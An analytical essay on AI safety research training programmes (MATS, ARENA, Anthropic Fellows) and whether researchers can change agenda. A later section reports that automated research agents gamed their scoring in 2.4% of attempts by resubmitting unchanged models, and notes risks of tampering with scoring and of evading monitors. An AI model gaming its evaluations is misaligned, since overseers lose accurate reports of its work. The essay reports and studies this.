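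A few streams give fellows more exposure to other people's research. The Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group, tells fellows to expect to spend about a quarter of their time collaborating or learning about others' research. Most of its fellows also work on several projects. But these projects all belong to the centre's own approach to explaining neural networks, so fellows learn about several questions within one agenda, not necessarily about a second agenda.

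What fellows learn from each other also depends on what the others are working on. In the winter of 2023–24, when MATS had 63 fellows, 52% of the final presentations included interpretability research. Fellows in other streams would have heard a lot about interpretability, but interpretability fellows would have heard less about other research areas. MATS planned to reduce interpretability's share in later programmes.

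MATS has also tried to teach breadth directly. That winter, it replaced the Alignment 201 course with a discussion series on AI safety strategy. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025), Ryan Kidd wrote that MATS had tried strategy workshops and reading groups many times, but fellows had generally engaged with them less than with the seminars. Another commenter suspected that this was because fellows compete for extension funding. Kidd replied that MATS had accepted 75% of the latest cohort for the extension, so the pressure might not be that great.

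The extension gives fellows more time for their existing project, but it can also broaden their experience. MATS interviewed fellows from its 2024 extension, who often described the main programme as a "melting pot of ideas" and the extension as the time to finish experiments and write papers. One fellow, Sara Price, valued the extension partly because it was less structured and made it easier to collaborate with people in other streams. But almost half of that group worked remotely and presumably met fewer people by chance.

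### Depth, breadth and taste

In its report on the winter of 2023–24, MATS defined depth, breadth and taste, the three qualities it selects for and develops in fellows. Depth requires enough technical ability to do new research in a specialist field. Breadth includes knowing the main organisations and agendas, having a "toolbox" of useful results from different subfields, and being able to review a literature. Taste includes knowing how to measure progress and when to pivot.

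Breadth in this sense is much less than working competence in several agendas. Someone who knows what control researchers are trying to do and can read their papers can't necessarily run a good control experiment. It may help a researcher decide which agenda to move to, but they would probably still need most of the retraining.

Research taste bears more directly on whether a field can change direction, because somebody has to notice that an agenda is failing. Fellows get some practice at this because they have to drop weak project ideas in the first few weeks, and MATS says that people willing to abandon their initial ideas tend to do well. Neel Nanda's stream has a longer trial period. For summer 2026, this was a five-week online exploration phase for about 32 people, only some of whom went on to the main programme, according to *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025).

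Dropping a project is much easier than dropping an agenda, though. Fellows can ask their mentor for another idea if their first one fails, but they have nobody obvious to ask if they conclude that the mentor's whole agenda is a mistake. MATS also tries to select people who already have research taste. Applicants for empirical research in the winter 2027 programme may have to take a standardised MATS test of research taste before they can choose streams. If alumni turn out to have good taste, that may be due as much to admissions as to training.

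At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, fellows rated their own improvement on ten-point scales. The average was 1.93 points for breadth of knowledge, 1.53 for depth of technical skills and 1.35 for research taste. Although the programme was built around one project, it appears to have improved breadth the most.

This is weak evidence. Most fellows were new to the field, and it is easier to learn what ten agendas are about than to get noticeably better at one, so a point of breadth may represent much less learning than a point of depth. There was also no comparison group, and some fellows would have learned a good deal anyway. When MATS asked fellows what they would have done that winter without the programme, 24% said alignment research on their own.

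People also change how they judge themselves as they learn. *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* reports that fellows in the previous cohort rated their understanding of the major alignment agendas 1.75 points higher after the programme than before it, but two of them gave themselves a lower score. Those two may have been inconsistent, since they could not see their earlier answers, or they may have learned enough to realise how much they didn't know.

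Mentors' ratings barely separate depth from breadth. Mentors score each fellow on skill in the research area, execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor, labelled overall quality, explained 60–69% of the variation in these scores in each of four cohorts. If the four scores had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 25%. Good fellows may be good at all four, or mentors who like a fellow's research may give high marks on all of them. Either way, the scores would be a poor guide to which fellows had gained breadth.

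### Can people learn taste on the job?

Kidd's remarks about strategy workshops were part of a longer argument about what MATS should teach. A commenter who hires for Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the forum LessWrong, said the quality of fellows had been falling for several cohorts. They claimed half of those finishing the programme could not really explain why AI might threaten human survival. The commenter accepted that recent fellows might be better machine-learning researchers than earlier ones, but thought they contributed less to the field.

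Kidd thought the claim about half the fellows was wrong, and said that measures of technical ability had consistently risen. MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. But Kidd agreed that, compared with three years earlier, the average fellow probably spent much more time on experiments than on strategy documents, and thought this was good. More and more mentors mainly wanted people who could carry out research. Kidd wrote that even most of the technical mentors whom the critic rated highly seemed to think that "strategy/research taste can be learned on the job".

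The two sides disagreed less on this point than their tone suggests. The critic agreed that people can often learn strategy and taste at work, but worried about recruiting people who don't already care about the danger. The critic also argued that a mentor can do good research without knowing what matters most for the field as a whole.

Another commenter, who was also mentoring at MATS, found most of the projects at a recent poster session fairly shallow. This mentor saw a conflict of interest, because mentors may want fellows to spend time thinking, while a fellow's career benefits most from a project that others can easily recognise as an achievement. The mentor had therefore started choosing people who would be happy to think for the whole programme, but did not yet know how well this would work.

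Arthur Conmy's stream tests interpretability techniques on safety problems. Conmy values a good sense of which step to take next, but tells applicants that steering a project is easier than teaching someone to work fast from scratch. A mentor might therefore put this kind of taste second to speed. That is sensible over 12 weeks, because they are more likely to finish something if the mentor supplies most of the judgement and the fellow does most of the work.

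Most jobs, though, are also within a single agenda. Someone who spends three years on interpretability will learn which interpretability questions are worth asking but may get little practice at judging whether interpretability is worth doing. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers did learn to make this kind of judgment at work, since they gave up first on sparse autoencoders and then on fully reverse-engineering networks. But they were an experienced team with the freedom to set their own direction, and most people in their first job have much less experience and freedom. Kidd's mentors may be right about taste within an agenda but too optimistic about taste in choosing between agendas.

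### Other ways to train a newcomer

ARENA, the London bootcamp, takes nearly the opposite approach, because everyone studies the same material until the last week. Its eighth programme, in May and June 2026, covered interpretability and evaluations, and included a week on reinforcement learning, new exercises on AI control and a new chapter on alignment science. Participants finish with a project of their own, for which ARENA suggests, for example, extending a method from an interpretability paper they have already learned to replicate.

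The Anthropic Fellows Program is closer to MATS, but a single company runs it. Fellows spend four months on an empirical project that fits Anthropic's research priorities. Mentors from the company guide them, and they aim to publish the result. More than 80% of fellows in previous cohorts produced papers. Anthropic planned the original pilot for 10 to 15 people, who would do safety research for six months. According to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, the programme now has five workstreams, including AI security, reinforcement learning and machine-learning systems.

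| | ARENA | MATS | Anthropic Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 4–5 weeks | 10–12 weeks, plus 6–12 months for most | 4 months |
| Main activity | Shared exercises, then a one-week project | Usually one project in one stream | One empirical project |
| Who sets the direction | Course authors, until the last week | Mentor and fellow, in varying proportions | Anthropic's priorities and mentors |
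| Breadth comes from | The curriculum | Peers, talks and seminars | Contact with other researchers |

ARENA probably does the most to help people move between the experimental agendas, relative to the time it takes. Participants do it once, for five weeks, which is about a tenth of a working year. In the illustrative model, the 15% of speed that generalists lose to breadth amounts to nearly eight weeks every year. But a week of exercises on evaluations only gives ARENA graduates a head start on retraining. It doesn't enable them to do evaluation research at 85% of a specialist's speed, so they are not generalists in the model's sense.

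Fellows at Anthropic learn one project well, and the company's priorities limit which projects they can choose. However, they mostly use open models and public interfaces instead of Anthropic's internal systems, so they can use their technical skills elsewhere. The four-month fellowship is also too short to make someone a specialist who would find it hard to change agenda. Fellows may be more likely to lose flexibility later, if they spend years in the agenda where they happened to write their first paper.

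The programmes can also complement each other. Someone who takes ARENA's course and then joins a MATS stream would have a shared base and some depth, which is roughly the T shape that MATS once described. It is hard to say whether this makes people better able to change agenda than going straight to a mentor, since people who do both may already be unusually curious or committed.

### The missing data on alumni

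There do not seem to be any published figures on how many MATS alumni later changed agenda. In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed its alumni and got 123 replies. The published results cover where people worked, whether they had published papers or received funding, and how MATS had helped them. Alumni most often said that MATS had given them better research or technical skills (32 people) or a stronger CV (30). The results don't compare the agenda that alumni worked on at MATS with their current one.

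MATS's website does include some people who changed agenda. Hobbhahn published on mechanistic interpretability during the programme and now runs Apollo Research, which is known for evaluations. Jesse Hoogland joined a stream on deceptive AI, became interested in how models develop during training, and now directs an organisation that studies this. Thomas Larsen worked with two theorists, continued at MIRI, founded an advocacy organisation, and later became a researcher at the AI Futures Project.

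These cases show that people can change agenda after their first stream. But MATS chose the profiles to attract applicants, so they leave out anyone who tried to change agenda and failed. All three people also later led or founded organisations, which is unusual. Hoogland and Hobbhahn may have moved easily because they could build a team around their new interests, while ordinary researchers have to persuade an employer to hire them.

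By MATS's count, 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. This is its best-known outcome figure, but it doesn't show how many alumni changed agenda. It would be the same whether all of those still in the field had stayed in the agenda they learned as fellows or all had moved to a different one.

The retention figure can even fall when alumni are better able to change direction. It would fall if broadly trained alumni had skills in demand outside the field and took better-paid jobs there, just as it would if an agenda collapsed and its researchers left for ordinary software jobs because they couldn't retrain. Someone who goes from alignment research to security work still counts as retained, even though alignment has lost a researcher. A funder can use the 75% to judge whether MATS brings people into the field for good, but not whether they can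 change agenda once there.

### A study that would measure mobility

MATS already has much of the data it would need to study how its alumni change agenda. It knows which stream each fellow joined, and its admissions analysis drew on records of alumni publications. Someone could sort each person's later papers into agendas, perhaps using the words in their abstracts, as Gautheron did with physicists. They could then calculate how many alumni had changed agenda after one, two and three years, how far they had moved, and how long they took to return to their usual publication rate. That last figure would directly estimate retraining time, and nobody has such an estimate for alignment.

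A high rate of change among alumni would not prove that MATS had made it easier for them to change agenda. Some fellows join whichever stream accepts them, then leave for the one they originally wanted. Others have barely started to specialise after three months, so their moves are weak evidence of what an experienced researcher would lose by switching. Comparing alumni with applicants who narrowly missed a place and entered the field another way would help. MATS put about 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026, so several years of waiting lists could supply a reasonably sized comparison group.

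Another useful study would look at people who had a reason to change agenda. Many fellows worked on sparse autoencoders before Google DeepMind's team gave that work lower priority in March 2025. A researcher could follow those alumni and compare them with people of similar experience who had worked on sparse autoencoders but never attended a broad programme. If the alumni found productive new work sooner, that would be much better evidence than any self-rating. The sample would be small, and MATS alumni may have been stronger researchers from the start, but the study could begin straight away.

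To test breadth more cleanly, MATS could offer a random half of its extension fellows two weeks in a second stream, then compare how many in each half had successfully changed agenda three years later. If the placement raised the share who changed from 20% to 30%, the experiment would need about 290 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. About 90 fellows from a cohort the size of summer 2026 would enter the extension, so this would take six or seven cohorts. Even with three cohorts a year, the full results would arrive about five years after the start, and the field might well have changed direction again by then.

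## Can a field change direction through its newcomers instead?

A growing field can change direction even if nobody in it changes agenda. Mechanistic interpretability grew mainly this way, and funders could try to build up other agendas by sending newcomers to them. This seems to require little extra training, because a newcomer has to learn some agenda anyway.

### What growth alone can do

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, 500 of them working on one agenda, and 250 newcomers join each year. If every newcomer goes to another agenda and nobody leaves, the old agenda's share falls to 500 / 1,250 = 40% after one year and 500 / 1,500 = 33% after two, without anyone retraining.

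With a smaller intake, the same change takes much longer. If *n* newcomers arrive each year, the old agenda's share after *t* years is 500 / (1,000 + *nt*), which falls to a third after 500 / *n* years.

| Newcomers a year, all sent elsewhere | Old agenda's share after two years | Years until it reaches a third |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 33% | 2 |
| 100 | 42% | 5 |
| 50 | 45% | 10 |

Even a field that isn't growing can shift this way if newcomers replace people who leave. If the field stays at 1,000 researchers, a tenth of those in every agenda leave each year, and all the replacements join agendas other than the old one, the old agenda's share falls to about 40% in two years.

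The best recent estimate, from 2025, is that about 600 full-time equivalents work on technical AI safety at nearly 70 active organisations, and that their number has grown by about 21% a year. At that rate, the old agenda in the example would fall to 34% in two years, almost as far as with 250 newcomers a year. The estimate is based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and a good deal of guesswork. It assumes that each organisation has had its current number of staff since it was founded, which makes the field look too large in earlier years and its growth too slow. One reader noticed that successive versions gave higher numbers for past years, and suggested that the current figure might be 50–100% too low. If so, the field had 900 to 1,200 people in 2025, close to the 1,000 in the example.

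However, nobody controls where all the newcomers go. Suppose the field grows by 21% a year but funders can direct only half of the newcomers, while the other half joins agendas in the same proportions as the existing field. The old agenda's share falls only to 42% after two years.

Even as the original agenda's share of the field falls, 500 people are still working on it, and if it has failed, the field is losing their work. Over two years, 250 newcomers a year would provide at most 500 person-years of research on other agendas, or about 280 if each took six months to become productive. Retraining the original 500 would provide 400 person-years if each lost 1.2 years of output, the first break-even in the illustrative model. Newcomers can therefore contribute about as much as retraining in the short run, but a field that needed to change direction quickly would benefit from both.

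### How a fellowship steers its intake

MATS alone is large enough to affect the make-up of the field. Its two main programmes in 2025 had about 175 fellows. Growth of 21% to a total of 600 implies that the whole field gained only about 100 people in a year. Some fellows worked on governance, and others would have entered the field anyway, but MATS still influenced which agenda many of them learned first.

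It does this mainly through its choice of mentors. MATS picks mentors first and then selects fellows to meet the mentors' specifications, because it thinks mentors are the best judges of who can contribute to their projects. In its report on the winter of 2023–24, it listed six questions it asks about a prospective mentor. Four are about the person and the agenda:

- How much would more work on this agenda reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe?
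- What do trusted experts think of the person and the agenda?
- How much "exploration value" does the agenda have, including the chance that it could bring about a new paradigm if the field needs one?
- How much experience does the person have of research and mentoring?

MATS also asks what a mentor would do without its support, and how supporting them would affect ideas and talent in the rest of the field. A mentor who already gets plenty of students through a university might therefore gain little from MATS. MATS worried that choosing too many mentors with one style of research could unintentionally steer the whole field, since it had about 60 fellows when it estimated that there were about 500 technical researchers.

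MATS wants a "diverse portfolio of research bets" that could still be useful if some agendas fail. The value of adding a mentor therefore depends on which other mentors MATS has chosen. But MATS plans only one programme at a time, and says it is unlikely to save much money for a later one. That makes sense when it is turning away good applicants, but it means MATS is not deliberately reserving places for an agenda that might need them in two years.

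By the winter of 2024–25, MATS had many more mentors to choose from. It received 87 mentor applications, requesting 223 fellows in total, for a programme with about 80 places. Twelve outside advisers scored the applicants out of ten, mostly rating people in areas they knew. MATS generally accepted applicants who averaged at least 7, then added some who scored between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied. For neglected areas, it paid special attention to specialist advisers. MATS calls this a "chain of trust", in which advisers select mentors, mentors select fellows, and fellows often select projects.

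Ryan Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026 that MATS was somewhat like a hedge fund, or more likely an index fund, because it has a broad portfolio, including a few "moonshots", and accepts many different theories of how to make AI safe. The comparison helps explain MATS's breadth, but it is misleading about direction because MATS has tried to be more active than an index fund. Most index funds hold companies in proportion to their market value, so a fellowship that worked the same way would give most of its places to agendas that were already large.

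### What happened to interpretability's share

Interpretability is the clearest test of this. It featured in about half of fellows' presentations in winter 2023–24. MATS thought mechanistic interpretability, at 37%, was over-represented, and planned to shift places towards evaluations, control and scalable oversight (research on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves).

The field seems to have changed direction through its newcomers within a year. In its summary of the winter 2024–25 programme, MATS says it deliberately reduced the proportion of interpretability research. Interpretability researchers made up 28% of prospective mentors but 18% of those accepted. MATS accepted 7 of 24 mentor applicants in interpretability, compared with 11 of 18 in oversight and control and 8 of 14 in evaluations.

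MATS (2025) lists every poster from the following summer by research track, and MATS (2026) gives the number in each category for winter 2026.

| Programme | What the share measures | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | Presentations featuring interpretability | 52% |
| Winter 2024–25 | Fellows, by their mentor's track | 23% (18 of 77) |
| Summer 2025 | Posters, by track | 15% (11 of 71) |
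| Winter 2026 | Posters, by category | 31% (17 of 54) |

Interpretability's share therefore appears to have fallen by more than half and then partly recovered. By winter 2026 interpretability was again the largest category, ahead of oversight and control with 13 posters.

The fall is probably smaller than it looks, because the 2023–24 figure included presentations that featured interpretability but belonged mainly to another agenda. In summer 2025, MATS put each poster in only one category. Iteg categorized a project on whether models can evade monitors of their internal activity as oversight and control, and some of the projects it categorized as evaluations used interpretability methods. Under the 2023–24 definition, the summer 2025 share would have been higher than 15%.

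The recovery is also hard to interpret. Part of it may come from a wider definition of interpretability. Several of the 2026 interpretability projects were about whether people can trust a model's written reasoning, which is closer to the broader work that Google DeepMind's team took up in 2025 than to reverse-engineering a network. Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, both at Google DeepMind, also supervised 6 of the 11 interpretability posters in summer 2025, so the share could change a lot if either of them took a few more fellows or took a summer off.

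Comparable figures do not seem to exist for the programmes that ran in summer and autumn 2026. That autumn, MATS (2026) added tracks on biosecurity and on founding organisations, and moved to three programmes a year. More frequent programmes should let it respond sooner when an agenda starts to look more or less promising, but the new tracks may take some places from alignment research.

The figures suggest that a fellowship can change its own mix of agendas within about a year, but the new mix may not last. They don't show whether the field's mix changed too. Fellows who learned evaluations may have taken jobs in interpretability, and people who entered by other routes may have taken up the agendas that MATS cut back.

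### Do mentors reproduce their own agendas?

A more basic objection is that established researchers will mostly choose people to do more established research. Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, argues that most alignment researchers are "streetlighting". The name comes from a joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth thinks researchers similarly choose problems they can make progress on instead of the ones that must be solved for humanity to survive.

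Wentworth explains this with two imagined newcomers, Alice and Bob, who enter the field through MATS or a similar route. Alice studies how to make an AI system reveal what it knows, even when people can't check its answers. After a few months she understands the problem much better, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. He produces small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. If this happens often enough, most of the field will end up working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

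Wentworth adds that people flinch from hard problems. A newcomer may briefly see the real difficulty, find nowhere to start, and go back to something easier before any funder can influence them. He would recruit people with about as much technical skill as a postdoctoral physicist and let them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

If Wentworth is right, choosing mentors first could make the problem worse. Bob would eventually become a mentor and choose fellows who wanted to work on debate, while Alice would have left alignment research and couldn't choose anyone. The field could keep growing without getting better at changing direction.

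Some details of MATS's process support this worry. Of the ten advisers whom MATS later named for winter 2024–25, at least six were mentors in either winter 2023–24 or summer 2025. MATS disregarded any ratings advisers gave themselves, but advisers could still favour research like their own. Six of the twelve advisers worked on control or closely related attacks on AI systems, six on some kind of interpretability, and only one on agent foundations.

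The rewards for fellows also resemble the ones in Wentworth's story. When MATS decided who could continue after the winter 2023–24 programme, it considered whether they had won outside funding, which meant impressing a grantmaker after only a couple of months of research. Even at the end of the programme, more than 60% of fellows saw their publication record as an obstacle to their career. This was fewer than at the start, whereas the number had risen during the previous programme. MATS thought the fall might be because fellows had concentrated on publishable projects instead of pivoting repeatedly. Concentrating on publishable projects is good for a fellow's CV, but it is also what Wentworth would expect fellows to do.

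Changes in MATS's portfolio also partly fit his argument. Its "agency" track covers agent foundations and research on cooperation between AI systems. In winter 2024–25, the track attracted 17% of prospective mentors but received 16% of mentor places and 13% of fellows. By my count of the posters, its share was again 13% in summer 2025 and 11% in winter 2026. MATS moved places from interpretability mainly to evaluations, oversight and control, which are also experimental agendas where a fellow can have results after ten weeks.

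This doesn't show that the experimental agendas are the wrong ones. Wentworth assumes the field is streetlighting and refers readers elsewhere for the evidence. He accepts that, under his selection model, the easy problems could be the right ones. One later reviewer of the essay argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation of problems people can make progress on, and that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. Another found his account of flinching insightful, but thought researchers with good taste could do great work by following their curiosity, without attacking the hardest problem directly.

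The selection effect limits the field's flexibility even if today's popular agendas are good ones. Agendas with quick results attract funders, mentors and fellows more easily, so a field that lets newcomers go wherever success is most visible will be slow to build up other agendas.

### Choosing unproven mentors on purpose

A programme can counteract this by reserving some places for mentors whose record alone would not earn them one. MATS already considers exploration value, takes some mentors with middling scores, and has said that giving a new mentor their first fellow can be more valuable than giving an experienced mentor an eighth. It also has a theory track for problems that it says scaling up current experimental methods may not solve.

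If MATS set aside 12 of the 120 places in a programme, six unproven mentors could each take two fellows. With three programmes of that size a year, it could try 18 such mentors. Most of their agendas might lead nowhere, but fellows who had to move on after three months would lose little.

It is hard to tell how far MATS has gone in this direction. In winter 2023–24, 16 of its 23 mentors were new to the programme, but some were already well-known researchers. Jesse Hoogland, a former fellow who came back as a mentor in a new agenda, is a better example. His case shows that a fellowship can help an agenda grow even when the agenda has few established mentors.

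However, relying on advisers' ratings limits this method, because a mentor with a strange but promising idea may score below 5 if nobody on the panel understands it. A programme that wants to explore unusual ideas would probably need to let one enthusiastic adviser occasionally overrule a low average, and accept sometimes looking foolish.

### A new agenda needs teachers

Even a programme that identifies the right agenda can send fellows to work on it only if someone can supervise them. In winter 2023–24, MATS asked mentors what they would give up by taking another fellow, and 95% said the extra time would have slowed their own projects. When asked how likely they were to recommend mentoring at MATS, they still averaged 8.2 out of 10, but far fewer than expected found that it had advanced their particular agenda.

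Fellows said their mentors spent an average of three hours a week communicating with them. At that rate, a mentor who took three fellows in each of three ten-week programmes would spend up to 270 hours a year on them, or about 15% of a working year of 1,800 hours. An established agenda with dozens of senior people can spare this time, but in a new agenda with only two, mentoring slows much of the research that fellows are supposed to learn from.

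If each mentor takes nine fellows a year, sending 250 newcomers to new agendas would require about 28 mentors. The shift to a third in two years therefore depends on those mentors being available from the start.

Suppose instead that a new agenda starts with two mentors, and that a third of its fellows stay and become mentors two years after they start. The agenda can take 18 fellows in each of the first two years, 72 in the third, 126 in the fourth and 342 in the fifth, so it can't absorb an intake of 250 until year five. If it started with ten mentors, it could take 90 fellows a year at first and 360 in year three, so eight more specialists at the beginning would save about two years. These numbers are only illustrative, and two years is probably too short for most people to become good mentors.

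Mentors could also come from other agendas. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, had moved from interpretability to evaluations, and in summer 2025 he supervised fellows who were building monitors to catch scheming AI systems. By the figures above, each mentor who moves makes room for nine fellows a year in the new agenda, so the ability to work in a second agenda may matter much more in a mentor than in a junior researcher.

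But a mentor who has just switched to an agenda has to learn it before teaching it, and may pass on habits from their previous one. A field that wants to redirect newcomers quickly needs some specialists in the new agenda before it becomes popular. Keeping ten potential mentors in each of six small agendas would take 60 people, or 6% of a field of 1,000. Funders would have to support them without knowing which group the next intake would need.

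## How is AI assistance changing the value of breadth and depth?

A new research agenda can take in newcomers only as fast as experienced people can supervise them. AI systems that read papers, write code and run experiments could ease the shortage of supervisors. They also make it easier to learn a new agenda and to keep up with several at once, so they may change how much the field gains from training generalists or specialists.

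### What employers want

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS staff interviewed 31 people in AI safety, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders. Their report, by yams, Jones and colleagues, described three types of people the field needs. Iterators run experiments quickly, and early in their careers may work on something simply because others say it is useful. Connectors link theory to experiments and often start agendas of their own. Amplifiers know enough to help with research but are most valuable as managers and communicators.

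Most employers wanted iterators above all, although technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff needed amplifiers more. Few wanted connectors, because a small organisation usually exists to pursue its founder's idea and has little use for a second founder. One interviewee complained that there were already plenty of "idea guys" without very good ideas. Funders of independent researchers also preferred proposals within a few promising directions to speculative new agendas.

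"Iterator" and "connector" describe what a researcher contributes, while breadth is how many agendas they can contribute to, so the types don't map onto specialist and generalist. Someone who has run only interpretability experiments is an iterator and a specialist. Ethan Perez, the report's main example of an iterator, has contributed to a wide range of empirical projects and is closer to a generalist. Connectors read widely, but yams and colleagues attribute a "single-agenda fixation" to most of them and say they anchor on their ideas more than iterators do, so a connector may be one of the hardest people to move to a new agenda. The comparison mostly leaves out amplifiers because research is not their main job. The types also blur as people gain experience.

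The 2024 interviews also suggest that an iterator hired from outside AI safety could need six months or more to learn the field, though this figure is a rough impression. Someone moving between two neighbouring alignment agendas already has some of that knowledge and might need less time. A new hire may also become useful well before reaching full output.

MATS conducted another 23 interviews in the last quarter of 2025. Employers still strongly preferred iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more routine experimental work. Their main constraint was a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others. Even organisations with money to hire were turning away promising juniors, because they could only take on people who needed little supervision.

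AI tools seemed to be making this worse. Experienced engineers got far more out of them, because they noticed when a model had designed a program badly and told it what to fix. Junior engineers often accepted the code as it was, and someone had to rewrite it later. Interviewees expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years.

When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, a MATS author replied that they had not checked systematically, but had the impression that AI companies increasingly wanted a mixture of connector and iterator, or at least iterators with exceptional research taste. Both reports summarise impressions, and employers may forecast their own needs poorly. The second set of interviews is also a year old, which is a long time given how quickly AI agents have improved.

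Even if employers are right, more demand for connectors might not mean more demand for generalists. A company that wants a new agenda may get it from someone who has thought about one problem for five years. The interviewees did recommend that researchers learn about forecasting, the economics of computing power and the assumptions behind different agendas. That education is broad, but it wouldn't make someone competent to work in several agendas.

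### What AI agents can already do

AI agents can do much of an iterator's job when success is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents to work on ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models: deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs), power seeking, hallucination, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success), social bias, privacy violations, concealed uncertainty, obeying jailbreaks, and obeying malicious instructions hidden in data.

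For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They began with a survey of the literature, which other agents had compiled. Each agent then proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The score on each was

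share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall.

Chen and colleagues' chart of every attempt shows that the best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents had never seen.

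For comparison, 28 researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for the same benchmarks. They had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

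A second experiment gives better evidence on whether the agents needed expert guidance. Thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. But both kinds of run drew on the same published literature, so the agents still depended on what specialists had already found. In a single test on sycophancy, removing the literature review reduced the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. The agents also stuck closely to established methods, and 98% of their sycophancy proposals used the same basic technique. They would presumably do worse on a new agenda with little literature to follow.

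These agents also help the field change direction. The same system moved from work on deception to work on privacy once it had a new briefing and new benchmarks, and nobody had to retrain. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. However, all ten tasks involved training a model to score better on tests of its behaviour, and an agent that does this well may be no help with agent foundations.

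Chen and colleagues originally titled the paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title makes a narrower claim. The agents can only work on failures that someone has already learned to measure. They also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the paper reports came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that optimizes harder for a high score could tamper with the scoring or choose only its best runs.

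Mistakes are harder to catch where there is no benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could look convincing while containing critical errors that neither people nor other agents notice. This could happen even if the agents were not trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then be wrongly confident that they had aligned a new model.

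### Can AI systems judge which research is worth doing?

There is no obvious benchmark for choosing what to work on, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) builds one from researchers' opinions. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for experimental safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart and felt strongly confident in both scores.

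The best model in August, Claude Fable 5, picked the researcher's favourite 60% of the time, and nearly all the others did no better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would pick the same favourite 77% of the time. A stricter comparison gives 83%, but covers only 50 of the pairs.

Opus had written each proposal in answer to a research question. Some of the models' trouble came from giving too much credit for answering that question well, although they had been instructed not to focus on this. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 was right 69% of the time.

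Greater general ability has not closed the gap. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, or about half the pairs right, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. According to Zvi, in *AI #195*, when the test is changed to remove a shortcut, scores have been falling over time, especially among OpenAI's models, which have dropped below chance. A score well below half would mean the model's preferences consistently run against the researchers', and Zvi suggests it might have a different philosophy of research. The test has so few pairs that the margin of error is around ten points either way, so a score slightly below half means little.

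The researchers were not very consistent either. Before discussing the proposals, they agreed with each other only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, but only among judgements in which they were strongly confident. They had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals, or six minutes each. One reader objected in the comments on *TASTE* that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

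*IdeaTaste* (2026) avoids the problem of hurried reviewers by comparing research proposals from six models with the papers that researchers in the same four areas published in 2026. The models had read the literature of those areas up to 2025. They chose the right tasks and methods but rarely the concrete approaches that people chose. Expert reviewers, who did not know which proposals came from AI, thought the models' ideas fell furthest short in their chances of success. They gave the lowest marks to ideas that no human paper shared, so the models do not seem to have found good directions that researchers had missed.

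Smaller-scale judgement looks easier to automate. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) collected points in long tasks where an agent had to choose between two ways forward, and used the outcomes to determine which was better. When a model trained on these choices advised another agent, that agent's success rate rose from 14.6% to 33.7%. AI may therefore learn to choose the next step in a project some time before it can be trusted to choose a research agenda.

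People also remain better at some ordinary research work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Two effects that pull in opposite directions

AI tools change two inputs to the illustrative two-agenda model. They shorten retraining, which favours specialists, because people can learn one agenda deeply and switch once it is clear where they are needed. They also reduce the research time lost to breadth, which favours generalists, because someone who can get a reliable summary of three literatures spends less time reading them.

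Suppose that without AI, a field of specialists and a field of generalists do equally well when specialists lose 1.2 years of output to retraining and generalists produce 85% as much as specialists. Now suppose that AI cuts the retraining loss to half a year, raises generalists' output to 95% of specialists', or does both.

| What AI changes (illustrative) | Specialists' total | Generalists' total |
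|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 340 | 340 |
| Retraining falls to half a year | 375 | 340 |
| Generalists' output rises to 95% | 340 | 380 |
| Both | 375 | 380 |

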